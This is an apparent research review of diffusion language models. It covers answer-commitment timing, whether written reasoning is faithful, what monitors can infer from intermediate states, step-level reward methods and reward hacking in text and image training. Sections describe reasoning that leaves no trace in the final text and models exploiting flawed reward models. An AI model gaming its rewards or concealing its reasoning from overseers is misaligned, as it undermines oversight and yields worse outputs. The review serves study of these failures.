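*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's text diffusion model, which starts from random tokens instead of masks and can replace any of them later. The prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 4, the top prediction was 9, which would be right if the range included 400, itself a square. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the square roots of the endpoints, and the answer changed to 8. The reasoning apparently changed an answer that comes before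 it in the text. In other cases, though, the model committed to an early answer before the reasoning had settled.

For masked models, when the sampler commits the answer is better evidence than when the model first predicts it correctly. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded when each token was committed. On MATH-500, with room for 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B committed the answer before the median reasoning token in 73.9% of responses, although the answer came last on the page. It typically did so after 23% of the steps. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of responses with this order from 15.9% to 24.5%.

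The order also depends on the model and on how many tokens it has to fill. With 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B typically committed 77% of its MATH-500 reasoning after the answer, but with 1,024 it committed only 2% after the answer. Dream-7B, adapted from a left-to-right model, committed 2% after the answer even with 512 tokens.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, found the reverse pattern when they prompted LLaDA to place the answer before the reasoning in its output. Their test problems required a calculation using a few numbers hidden in a long passage. LLaDA committed the answers to simple sums after about 10 of 256 steps and those to nested expressions after about 203. The sampler fills in high-confidence tokens first, so it leaves hard answers masked while it develops the reasoning.

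Waiting to commit to an answer isn't enough if the problem is too hard, as LLaDA solved only one of 109 nested expressions. But over all difficulty levels, printing the answer before the reasoning lowered LLaDA's accuracy only from 69.0% to 57.3%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model that in this format has to commit to an answer before writing any reasoning, fell from 91.8% to 29.4%.

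### Delaying the answer

Commitment times can rule out some influences on an answer. In a standard masked model, text unmasked after the answer can't have affected it. Experiments are needed to show whether text unmasked earlier did affect it.

Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions, with 280 masked positions for reasoning followed by one for the answer letter. Without intervention, LLaDA-8B filled in the letter after about 2% of the steps, when only about six tokens were visible. The researchers then prevented it from filling the answer position until step 140. As a control, they instead blocked a reasoning position that would have been filled at about the same time as the answer.

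| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than the control did. These models carry only visible tokens from one step to the next, so the text that appeared during the delay must have changed some answers. Written reasoning can therefore contribute to the answer if it appears before the answer does.

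But the delay often made no difference. For LLaDA-8B, it corrected 4.5% of the answers and spoiled 1.2%, so about 94% stayed right or stayed wrong. The model chose correctly 86.7% of the time with almost no visible reasoning, although the wrong options came from other problems and may have been easy to reject. For most of these questions, the printed explanation didn't produce the answer, as suspected.

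Even so, the answer needn't be a guess, because each pass through the network processes the whole question and every position, including the masked ones. *SilentWAM*, a driving system by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), shows that masked positions can hold useful information. It represents future video frames entirely by masks and plans a route from the network's hidden states at those positions, without filling them in. Including the masked frames lowered the collision rate on one benchmark from 0.18% to 0.06%. SilentWAM was trained to use these states, so the result doesn't show that language models reason this way.

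An early answer may also influence the explanation, because every later step takes it as input. If the answer is wrong, the explanation may be written to fit it. Yeom and colleagues tested a sampler that could commit tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost mask, which keeps an answer at the end of the text from being filled in before the explanation. On GSM8K, with a prompt that specified only the answer format, this corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the answer had come first and 16.4% of the others. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that early commitment caused the errors. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) similarly found that the problems diffusion language models can solve in free order are largely a subset of those they can solve from left to right.

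### Re-masking and the timing of meaning

Another way to test for influence is to erase part of the text partway through generation and see what else changes. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, did this with LLaDA-8B-Base, using Wikipedia passages of 10 to 25 tokens with 40% of the tokens masked. Lu re-masked 20% of the tokens at one of 32 steps and let the model continue. Final accuracy fell by about one point when the re-masking happened at the start and by about 11 points when it happened midway.

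Nearly all of the midway loss (10.92 of 10.96 points) came from the erased tokens. The other masked positions hardly changed, but by then most of their predictions had long been stable. The loss at step 2 was smaller (3.1 points), and almost all of it came from the other positions. Early tokens therefore seem to influence the rest of the text more than later ones do. The passages contained no reasoning or answers, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation supports a conclusion.

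Lu also measured when predictions stop changing. Numbers settled first, after 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns (4.1), verbs (4.5), and function words and punctuation (about 5). Simple classifiers that read the network's hidden states identified a word's part of speech far more often than the exact word, though a third of the test words never occurred in the classifiers' training data. Their accuracy barely changed during the run, from 57.9% to 60.2% for part of speech and from 13.4% to 15.5% for the exact word, so the results show that part of speech is easier to detect but not that it emerges first.

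*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) gives more direct evidence that meaning settles before wording. The researchers added noise to the model's representation of the prompt during a short window of the run and compared the result with the output of an undisturbed run. Across 100 prompts, early noise changed the meaning considerably, while late noise mainly changed the wording.

Confidence is a less helpful sign of whether a token is correct. In Lu's runs, tokens that turned out correct ended with an average confidence of 0.877, compared with 0.819 for wrong ones. In the run Lu examined in detail, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3 to 42 percentage points. All of Lu's results come from one model and three runs with 200 test passages each, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

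### What an overseer could learn

Low token confidence can help an overseer, whether a person or another model, narrow the search for mistakes, but it can't certify that the remaining text is correct. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, tested this by changing one token in a working program so that it failed. The changed token had the lowest confidence in only 17.8% of cases for LLaDA-8B-Base and 9.4% for Dream-7B-Base. It was among the five lowest in 77.0% and 59.0% of cases, respectively. Ordinary training corrects the network only at masked positions, so it doesn't teach the network to assign low confidence to visible tokens that are wrong.

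DiffusionGemma poses a further difficulty because it passes vectors as well as tokens from step to step. Engels and colleagues found that these vectors are mostly readable. When they kept only information about tokens with a probability above 3%, benchmark scores stayed the same. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same or a nearby position.

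They also gave finished responses, including the written reasoning, to monitoring models that had to infer what had influenced an answer or how it was reached. The monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, its left-to-right counterpart. However, DiffusionGemma writes long responses in 256-token sections, one after another, so this is only weak evidence about reasoning within a single section.

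Some of the reasoning behind an answer leaves no trace in the finished text. In one task, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. It often wrote the number first, used it to compute later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". An overseer would have to see the intermediate states to notice this, and reading every step adds to the work of monitoring.

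Even a complete record can leave the order of some tokens unknown, because a model can commit several at once. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* that DiffusionGemma commits roughly 13 to 26 at a time. An overseer could still learn from the record when an answer became final, whether it had changed before then, and which parts of the explanation came too late to affect it. To find out whether the earlier parts affected the answer, the overseer would have to change or delay them and run the model again.

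## Rewards for unmasking steps

A person can read half-masked text, but training requires a score for it, and process reward models (PRMs) for written mathematics already produce one. Xie and colleagues tried such a model directly. They trained LLaDA-8B with diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for masked language models that gives every token the final reward, and added the scores of a PRM built on Mistral-7B to score solutions written from left to right.

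The PRM's input format has a tag at the end of each reasoning step, so Xie and colleagues inserted one every 16 timesteps during generation. The process reward was the PRM's average score over these intervals. Diffu-GRPO normally fills two tokens per timestep and generates text in blocks of 32 tokens, so 16 timesteps cover one block. These tags mark fixed lengths of text and can fall in the middle of a sentence.

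The PRM frequently returned an invalid value instead of a score, probably because the text wasn't in the expected format. Replacing these values with zeros added noise to the reward. Each training iteration took about 7.6 seconds, compared with 3.2 for plain diffu-GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent for three answer lengths. Its last column shows DPR, the method Xie and colleagues propose instead. They also tested DPR on the arithmetic task Countdown.

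| Task | Length (tokens) | Untrained | diffu-GRPO | With PRM | With DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.7 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 72.9 |
| | 256 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| | 512 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 128 | 26.0 | 33.2 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| | 256 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| | 512 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 38.4 |
| Countdown | 128 | 20.7 | 33.2 | – | 51.6 |
| | 256 | 19.5 | 31.3 | – | 52.0 |
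| | 512 | 16.0 | 37.1 | – | 56.3 |

On GSM8K, the PRM made no difference on average. On MATH, it lowered accuracy at every length, and during training the PRM's score rose steadily while accuracy fell. With 500 test problems, each MATH figure has a standard error of about two points, so the decline during training is stronger evidence than any single gap in the table. But these results come from one PRM with one rule for placing tags, and a PRM trained on partly masked text might do better.

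### Comparing completions

The denoising process reward (DPR) avoids reading the unfinished text. It asks how much more often the model succeeds from an intermediate state than from the beginning:

R_process = (share of correct completions from x_t) − (share of correct answers from the fully masked start)

For each response, training picks a random timestep, appends 64 masks to the text generated by that point, and has the same model complete the response. GRPO already generates the answers from the fully masked start. The process reward is added to the response's advantage only if that advantage is positive.

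Suppose two of six responses are correct, so the accuracy from the start is 0.33. This version of GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the correct responses an advantage of +0.67 and the wrong ones −0.33. If five of six completions from the middle of the first correct response succeed, its process reward is 0.83 − 0.33 = +0.50 and its total is 1.17. If only one of six completions from the middle of the second correct response succeeds, its process reward is −0.17 and its total is 0.50. The wrong responses stay at −0.33 no matter how promising their middle states were.

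Xie and colleagues chose the restriction to positive advantages so that training wouldn't penalize correct answers, but the published formula can still penalize them on easy problems. If five of six responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of only +0.17. If half the completions from a state in one of these correct responses succeed, that state has a process reward of −0.33, which brings its total to −0.17.

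DPR compares two different ways of finishing, so it only resembles a measure of what all the steps up to x_t contributed. A completion from the middle has only 64 new tokens to reach an answer, so DPR favors text that is already close to one. Accordingly, halfway through a 128-token Countdown run, filling in all remaining masks at once gave the right answer in 27.3% of cases after training with DPR, compared with 6.6% after plain diffu-GRPO. The result also depends on which timestep training picks, since correct answers can appear midway and then disappear.

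DPR gives every token in a response the same total advantage, so it changes how much each correct response counts. Despite its name, it doesn't assign credit to individual steps or identify which part of a response helped.

The gains on Countdown are far too large to be due to chance. Accuracy on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles also rose, by 4 to 7 points over diffu-GRPO. On GSM8K, the gains were 0.3, 2.4 and 0.5 points. On MATH, DPR was 2.8 points better at 256 tokens but 1.2 worse at 128 and 0.8 worse at 512. Xie and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 training steps and reported the best, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

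Much of the Countdown gain depends on how DPR is added to the advantage. Adding it for all responses instead of only the good ones lowered the score at 128 tokens from 51.6% to 41.0%. Comparing all pairs of timesteps gave 55.1% but increased the time per iteration from 3.4 to 6.2 seconds.

### Branching from a masked state

*Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Oba, Furuta and Okazaki, 2026) introduces DISPO, which compares different ways of filling the same masked positions. During an ordinary run, the network computes token probabilities for every masked position at every step. DISPO stores these probabilities, returns to one of the intermediate states, and draws two complete fillings from the probabilities stored for that state. DISPO scores both with the usual final reward, and each filling's advantage is its reward minus the average of the two.

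In the puzzle "72 − 68 + [mask] = 13", suppose the two sampled fillings are 9 and 5. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Training makes 9 more likely and 5 less likely in this state. It doesn't change the probabilities of 72 and 68, which are the same for both fillings. If both fillings were wrong, both advantages would be zero and the state would provide no training signal. Advantages are usually zero, as only 17.8% of randomly chosen states produced fillings with different rewards.

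Oba and colleagues added DISPO to diffu-GRPO and to SPG, a newer method that also uses only the final reward but estimates the model's probabilities differently. The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three answer lengths. The DPR results come from a separate training setup with a different compute budget.

| Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
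| Untrained | 8.0 | 18.7 | 74.5 | 31.5 |
| diffu-GRPO | 14.1 | 33.9 | 78.1 | 36.5 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 53.3 | 79.2 | 36.8 |
| diffu-GRPO + DISPO | 31.4 | 53.9 | 79.9 | 37.8 |
| SPG | 26.2 | 67.2 | 79.9 | 37.4 |
| SPG + DISPO | 43.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 | 38.5 |

DISPO improved both methods on every task. But SPG alone, which scores no intermediate states, reached 67.2% on Countdown, well above DPR and above DISPO with diffu-GRPO. The large Countdown gains over diffu-GRPO therefore reflect the weakness of that baseline as much as the need for step-level rewards. The Sudoku results are better evidence for DISPO because it added about 17 points to both methods.

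The drawback of these fillings is that DISPO draws every token independently. Oba and colleagues prove that their update raises the expected reward of such one-pass fillings, but at test time the model fills the gaps over many steps. Christie and colleagues found that independent draws say little about a heavily masked sequence when tokens must fit together and invalid sequences earn no informative reward. Sudoku and Countdown have this character. The results fit the warning: on Sudoku, DISPO averaged 23.3% when it mostly branched from late states, 21.9% when it chose states uniformly and 19.4% when it mostly branched from early ones. (These runs gave the branching loss a lower weight than the 31.4% run.)

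DISPO adds no multi-step runs, but its extra scoring and probability calculations cut training throughput to about 40% of the baseline's. It still overtook diffu-GRPO on Sudoku within the same training time.

### A learned value for each step

*Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes TraceRL, a method that replaces repeated completions with a value model. The value model is a masked diffusion network. For each unmasking step, it takes the text in place before the step as input and predicts the future reward at every position the step will fill. The step's value is the average of these predictions. The training target comes from the verified final answer.

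TraceRL then credits each step with its own gain in value plus a discounted share of the later gains. Suppose the values before three steps are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, and the final answer earns a reward of 1. With no discount for the passage of time, the credit depends on λ, the weight that carries later gains back to earlier steps:

| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own gain only) | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
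| 0.5 | +0.38 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| 1 (all later gains) | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.50 |

The middle step receives negative credit at λ = 0 because it lowers the predicted chance of success, but it receives positive credit at the other two settings. Each token's credit also depends on the value predicted at its own position, so tokens filled in the same step can receive different amounts. For models that attend to the whole text at once, TraceRL can merge several neighboring steps into one to save computation, which makes the credit coarser.

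TraceRL raised the accuracy of SDAR-4B-Chat, a model that fills in text block by block, from 70.2% to 75.6% on MATH500 and from 15.6% to 18.7% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its LiveBench score fell from 14.0% to 12.9% with the same sampler. An 8-billion-parameter version improved from 74.3% to 78.5% on MATH500.

These gains come from TraceRL as a whole, which can also run without the value model by giving every step the final reward. Its other main feature is training on the partly masked states that the sampler visits, whereas diffu-GRPO estimates probabilities from a fully masked answer. To test the importance of such states without rewards, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Dream-7B on 2,000 worked solutions, using different masking methods with equal computation. Accuracy on MATH500 was 45.1% with random masks, 52.6% when training revealed the text block by block from left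 to right, and 54.4% when it followed the model's own unmasking order. Training on realistic states can therefore improve accuracy substantially even when those states are not scored.

### Choosing which steps to train on

Pivot-SD, which Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Pivot-SD*, published in October 2026, trains on only ten tokens per response. It selects the tokens that did most to settle the rest of the text. The measure is the drop in entropy over the positions that stay masked after a step:

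g(t) = (total entropy before the step − total entropy after it) / number of positions still masked

If 40 positions in the current block remain masked and their total entropy falls from 48 to 28, g is 0.5. The sampler already runs the network before and after every step, so computing g requires no extra passes. The ten steps with the highest g are the pivots.

If the final answer is correct, training raises the probability P of each pivot token by minimizing −log P. If it is wrong, training minimizes −log(1 − P), which penalizes confident choices most. The loss is 2.3 at P = 0.9 and 0.22 at P = 0.2. Training replays each pivot in the partly masked state where the model originally chose it, and applies no loss to other tokens.

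Kim and colleagues generated four responses to each of 200 questions with the untrained LLaDA-8B and trained on this fixed set. They used separate sets for the two mathematics benchmarks and for programming. These are the accuracies in percent at 256 tokens:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 75.1 | 32.3 | 43.1 |
| diffu-GRPO, 2,000 questions | 35.2 | 77.6 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
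| Pivots of correct responses only | 32.2 | 72.5 | 35.4 | 43.7 |
| Tokens from random steps | 29.9 | 76.5 | 39.0 | 44.8 |
| All masked tokens at pivot steps | 35.0 | 74.4 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
| Pivot-SD | 37.5 | 79.5 | 40.4 | 47.1 |

Pivot-SD did best on all four benchmarks and took 2.8 hours on two GPUs, compared with 22.9 hours for the diffu-GRPO run. The random-step control used the same final answers and losses but scored below the untrained model on MATH, so the choice of steps matters. It matters mainly for the penalties, since training only on the pivots of correct responses brought little benefit and lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

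A pivot is influential, but it may be correct or incorrect. If a model sets up an equation correctly and makes an arithmetic error ten lines later, the setup may well be a pivot, in which case Pivot-SD will penalize it. Kim and colleagues point out that the method leaves most valid tokens in a failed response untouched. However, it still penalizes valid pivots. The penalty weight also needed adjusting between tasks, and was 5 for GSM8K, 1 for MATH and 0.02 for programming.

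Masked image generators pose the same problem of choosing steps. Mask-GRPO, developed by Luo and colleagues, gives every round the final reward, here a CLIP score. It raised Show-o's GenEval accuracy from 53% to 73%, but revisiting 50 rounds for every image is slow. Training with only 20 rounds and evaluating with 50 was faster but slightly reduced quality.

*MaskFocus* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on the six rounds, out of 64, that change the image most. After each round, it measures how similar the generator's currently predicted image is to the finished one, using embeddings that summarize each picture. A round's importance is the absolute change in this similarity. If the similarity goes from 0.50 to 0.62, then 0.58, then 0.80, the three rounds score 0.12, 0.04 and 0.22. The selected rounds all receive the finished image's advantage.

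MaskFocus raised the GenEval accuracy of the generator Meissonic from 54% to 76%. An earlier method that favors heavily masked rounds reached 73%. Picking early rounds at random instead of by importance gave 72%. Zhang and colleagues found that picking at random from the first 40% of rounds tended to lead to reward hacking late in training. MaskFocus and the earlier method scored nearly the same on measures of human preference.

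Like Pivot-SD, MaskFocus measures the size of each round's influence and takes the direction from the final reward. A round that makes the picture less similar to the finished image counts as much as one that makes it more similar by the same amount.

### Correct tokens at the wrong time

A masked model also has to select which positions to fill next. Developers can train a small network, called an unmasking policy, to make this choice so that the model fills more positions per pass without losing accuracy. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (Sakurai, Xu and Yoon, October 2026) compares two ways of labeling a position as ready to fill. Both start from a reference run of a more cautious sampler.

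The usual label marks a position as ready if the model's current prediction matches the final text of the reference run. Sakurai and colleagues propose an alternative, trajectory contraction, which marks a set of positions as ready only if filling them produces a later state of that run. Suppose the reference run fills in 72, then 68, then 9, and the model currently predicts 72, 60 and 9. The usual label marks 72 and 9 as ready, because both match the final text. Trajectory contraction marks only 72, because filling in both would give "72 − [mask] + 9", which never occurred in the reference run.

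Across the training data, 28.7% of the positions that the usual label accepts would leave the reference run in this way. Leaving it isn't always a mistake, since 68 is still the only number that gives 13 in the example. But an early token becomes input to every later prediction, and policies trained with the stricter label reached the same accuracy in fewer passes. The advantage was largest when the policy filled many tokens at once. At the highest accuracy targets, the usual label could be better.

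The full method, OnTrack, trains on reference runs that ended in a correct answer and uses both the model's confidence and its internal activations. On GSM8K, it generated 331 tokens per second while keeping 98% of the accuracy of filling one token at a time, compared with 242 for the fastest alternative. On MATH-500, it fell just short of the 98% target at any speed. Because OnTrack leaves the language model unchanged, it can produce good answers faster but is not meant to improve them.

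### Scoring finished reasoning

A PRM can work well with a masked model if it scores finished sentences, as in *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching*. The method takes four complete solutions from LLaDA and keeps the whole of the best one, plus every sentence from the others that scores above a threshold. It arranges these sentences by their original position. A small left-to-right model then reads them with their scores and works out the answer again.

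| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, one solution | 78.8% | 37.6% |
| Majority vote over four | 85.1% | 42.0% |
| Solver reads all four solutions | 86.6% | 46.0% |
| Solver reads the best solution | 90.1% | 49.2% |
| Solver reads the best solution and high-scoring sentences | 91.5% | 54.2% |

Stitching sentences together, rather than giving the solver only the best solution, raised accuracy by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on MATH500. The result doesn't depend much on using a left-to-right solver. When LLaDA itself recomputed the answers, accuracy was 90.3% on GSM8K and 52.0% on MATH500. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a left-to-right model, scored 64.2% on MATH500 without stitching, though it took about twice as long.

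The PRM was mostly reliable on this material. GPT-5.6 had labeled 2,016 sentences as right or wrong. Of the sentences the PRM accepted, 89% were labeled right, and it accepted 89% of all those labeled right. In 40 of 50 failed problems, adding one missing sentence did not repair the answer. Among the other ten, LLaDA had never generated the missing sentence in seven, the PRM had rejected it in one, and the stitching or the solver caused the failure in two.

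Comparing the stitching method with the training experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masks, because stitching also uses different PRMs, marks steps at sentence boundaries and only selects from existing text. The model that wrote the text is never trained on the scores, so it can't adapt to the PRMs' weaknesses.

### Judging the state or its completions

The methods differ in what they examine and in where their idea of a good step comes from:

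| Method | What it examines | What decides whether a step was good |
|---|---|---|
| PRM on LLaDA | Text during generation | A PRM trained on finished solutions |
| DPR | Multi-step completions of the state | Final answers |
| DISPO | One-pass completions of the state | Final reward |
| TraceRL | The state, through a value model | Final reward |
| Pivot-SD | Drop in uncertainty | Final answer |
| MaskFocus | Change in the predicted image | Final reward |
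| OnTrack | The state, through a policy | A successful reference run |
| Stitching | Finished sentences | A PRM |

Of the methods that handle unfinished samples, only the PRM on LLaDA evaluated whether the content so far was sound, and it failed. TraceRL and OnTrack also take the state as direct input, but they were trained on how runs ended. The other methods use the state only to choose where to branch or which tokens to train on.

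Rewards based on outcomes can reinforce false reasoning. In a Countdown response, for example, a model might write "72 − 68 is 5, and adding 9 gives 13" and then give the correct expression, 72 − 68 + 9. The arithmetic is false, but the answer receives the full reward. If most completions from that sentence also end in the right expression, DPR will reinforce the sentence, and a value model trained on final answers will score it highly. A PRM that works as intended would give the sentence a low score.

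In practice, training on outcomes may still improve the reasoning. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether a reader could reach the final answer by following the written steps. On both Countdown and GSM8K, far more responses passed this check after training with DPR than after training with diffu-GRPO. The check could miss some false steps, since it tests whether the steps lead to the answer.

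Sudoku allows a stricter check of whether any filled cell breaks a rule. Jeon and colleagues use this check to guide sampling in VGB. Oba and colleagues use it only to analyze their trained models, recording the step at which the first violation occurs. Models trained with DISPO made their first violation later than models trained with diffu-GRPO, even though DISPO's rewards came only from completed grids.

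## How intermediate rewards are exploited

Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the output doesn't improve. Some forms exist only because a method scores unfinished samples. Others come from flaws in the final reward and would remain even if the method scored only finished samples.

| Exploit | Remains without intermediate scores? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished samples score well with a judge that never trained on such samples | No | Observed in one experiment |
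| The predicted clean sample scores well but the finished one doesn't | No | Bias observed in rankings, exploitation in training only argued |
| Low early scores make later gains look larger | No | Only argued |
| Guidance from a few predicted samples overshoots | No | Proved in simple cases, visible in example images |
| Finished samples exploit flaws in the final reward | Yes | Observed many times |
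| Denser feedback worsens the exploitation of those flaws | No | Suggested by one method's results |

### Exploits of unfinished samples

The clearest case of a reward model failing on inputs unlike its training data is the process reward model whose score rose while LLaDA's accuracy on MATH fell. Image generators carry the same risk. Liang and colleagues show that early latents, when decoded, are too blurry for evaluators such as CLIP and BLIP. Scores for such inputs can be nearly arbitrary, so training could favor whichever odd inputs happen to score highest. The decoded images show that early latents are a poor fit for these evaluators, but they don't show that a generator exploits this.

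A generator could also learn to improve its early predictions in ways that make the final image worse. If a step reward scores the predicted clean sample, committing early to a simple, sharp picture raises the score, even if it makes detail harder to add later. Yu and colleagues found that early scores favor cartoonish images, but they used the scores to rank samples, not to train the generator. When Deng and colleagues trained on one-step predictions, the results were worse than with the final reward alone. The cause could be exploitation or just inaccurate scores.

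If a method rewards gains but ignores drops, a model can exploit it in a different way, by lowering its score and then raising it. Suppose one run goes straight from 0.5 to 0.6, while another drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and then climbs to 0.6. Counting both rises and drops gives each run 0.1, because the gains telescope, but counting only the rises gives the second run 0.4.

The trick can also work if training can change the baseline score. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) rewards each step of a language model's reasoning for raising the log-probability of the correct answer. A model could increase this reward by making the answer look less likely before the step. To prevent this, the method treats the earlier log-probability as a fixed number as a precaution, so that no gradient flows through it. GRPO already treats all scores as fixed numbers, so the image methods based on it don't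 have this weakness.

### Overshooting with a sound reward

Guidance can overshoot even when the reward has no flaws. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove this in *Are we really tilting?* for cases simple enough to solve exactly. They study samplers that steer toward the reward-tilted distribution in a direction estimated from a few predicted finished samples.

In the simplest case, a finished sample is one number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s, and the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The tilted distribution multiplies the bell curve by exp(λ·r(x)), where λ is the guidance strength (1/β in the earlier notation). The product is another bell curve:

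mean = 2λs·a/(1 + 2λs), variance = s/(1 + 2λs)

To reach it, the sampler follows the gradient of log E[exp(λ·r(x₀)) | x_t]. The finished samples compatible with a noisy state also form a bell curve, whose mean m depends on the state and whose variance v depends only on the noise level. Averaging over this curve gives

log E[exp(λ·r(x₀)) | x_t] = −λ(m − a)²/(1 + 2λv) + a term that is the same for all states at that noise level

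With only one predicted sample, there is nothing to average inside the logarithm, so the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving λ·r(x₀). The average of this over many small steps is −λ(m − a)² − λv. Its gradient has the right direction but is too large by a factor of 1 + 2λv. The usual shortcut of scoring the average prediction m instead of a random sample gives the same gradient here, so it has the same error.

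Adding up these pulls gives the effect on the finished samples. Let q be the share of the variance that the noisy state already determines, so that v = s(1 − q) and q rises from 0 at t = 1 to 1 at t = 0. As q rises by a small amount dq, one-sample guidance shrinks the standard deviation by a fraction λs·dq. Over the whole run this multiplies the standard deviation by e^(−λs), so the final variance is s·e^(−2λs). Exact guidance divides each pull by 1 + 2λs(1 − q), which gives the correct final variance, s/(1 + 2λs).

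For s = 1 and a = 1, the results are:

| Guidance strength λ | Mean, exact | Mean, one sample | Variance, exact | Variance, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

At λ = 1, the samples cluster around a point slightly beyond the best one and have less than half the variance they should. Using more predicted samples helps only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the result with k samples differs from the one-sample result by at most a constant times √(log k).

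Their remedy, reward damping, divides the guidance strength by the factor that was missing:

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λv), with v = s·t²/(t² + (1 − t)²·s)

With λ = 1 and s = 1, the strength starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway through, and is 0.89 at t = 0.2. Damping therefore weakens guidance most at high noise, where the outcome is least certain. It takes no extra computation. It is exact only if the variance is known and equal in all directions, so for real images s is a setting to tune.

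Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested guidance on the image generator FLUX.1-dev. When the reward favored brightness in one part of the picture, ordinary guidance removed a welder, while damped guidance kept the welder. When the reward favored blue, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur. Damped guidance matched or beat guidance from eight predicted samples while using an eighth of the computation per step. These comparisons rest on example images, so they don't show how often damping helps.

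Guidance from a few predictions can also fail to favor the better of two kinds of sample. Suppose finished samples are split equally between a cluster around a negative number and a cluster around a positive one, and the reward is R points lower for every negative sample. The tilted distribution puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of the samples in the positive cluster, or 95% at λR = 3. Guidance leaves the share at 50% however many predictions it uses, because the reward has no gradient within either cluster. With a smoother reward, the predictions still mostly land in the cluster nearest to the current state, so a better cluster far away has little influence.

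Best-of-n sampling does choose between clusters, picking a positive sample with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is 94% for four samples. But this probability doesn't depend on λR. At λR = 1 it should be 73%, so best-of-four favors the better cluster too strongly. Methods that copy and drop samples, such as FK steering, can also shift weight between clusters, and the proof doesn't cover them.

### Flaws in the final reward

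Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that reward hacking can be serious even without intermediate rewards. They used only scores of finished images to train Janus-Pro, which generates image tokens in a fixed order. The scores came from HPS, which predicts human preferences; the object detector Grounding DINO; and the fine-tuned outcome verifier that Guo, Zhang and colleagues had built for Show-o.

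Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less closely, and its measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the verifier produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the center, and lowered aesthetic and human preference scores. Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly. Under every reward, the images contained structural errors such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

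The reward models often failed to penalize these errors. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts. With ties counted as half, HPS ranked the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, the verifier in 56%, ImageReward in 68% and an aesthetic score in 42%. The verifier gave both images the same score in 149 pairs.

The remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. An automatic search over about 200 labeled images improved the wording of the question. ArtifactReward ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, though the comparison favors it because the search used images of this kind. The table shows how GPT-4o rated images from the larger Janus-Pro model on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge:

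| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone raised the ratings for aesthetics but lowered those for realism and prompt match, as expected from reward hacking. Training with ArtifactReward raised realism above the untrained model's level, but most of the gain in aesthetics disappeared. On the smaller Janus-Pro model, HPS improved all three ratings over the untrained model, so a reward with known flaws can still improve a weak generator.

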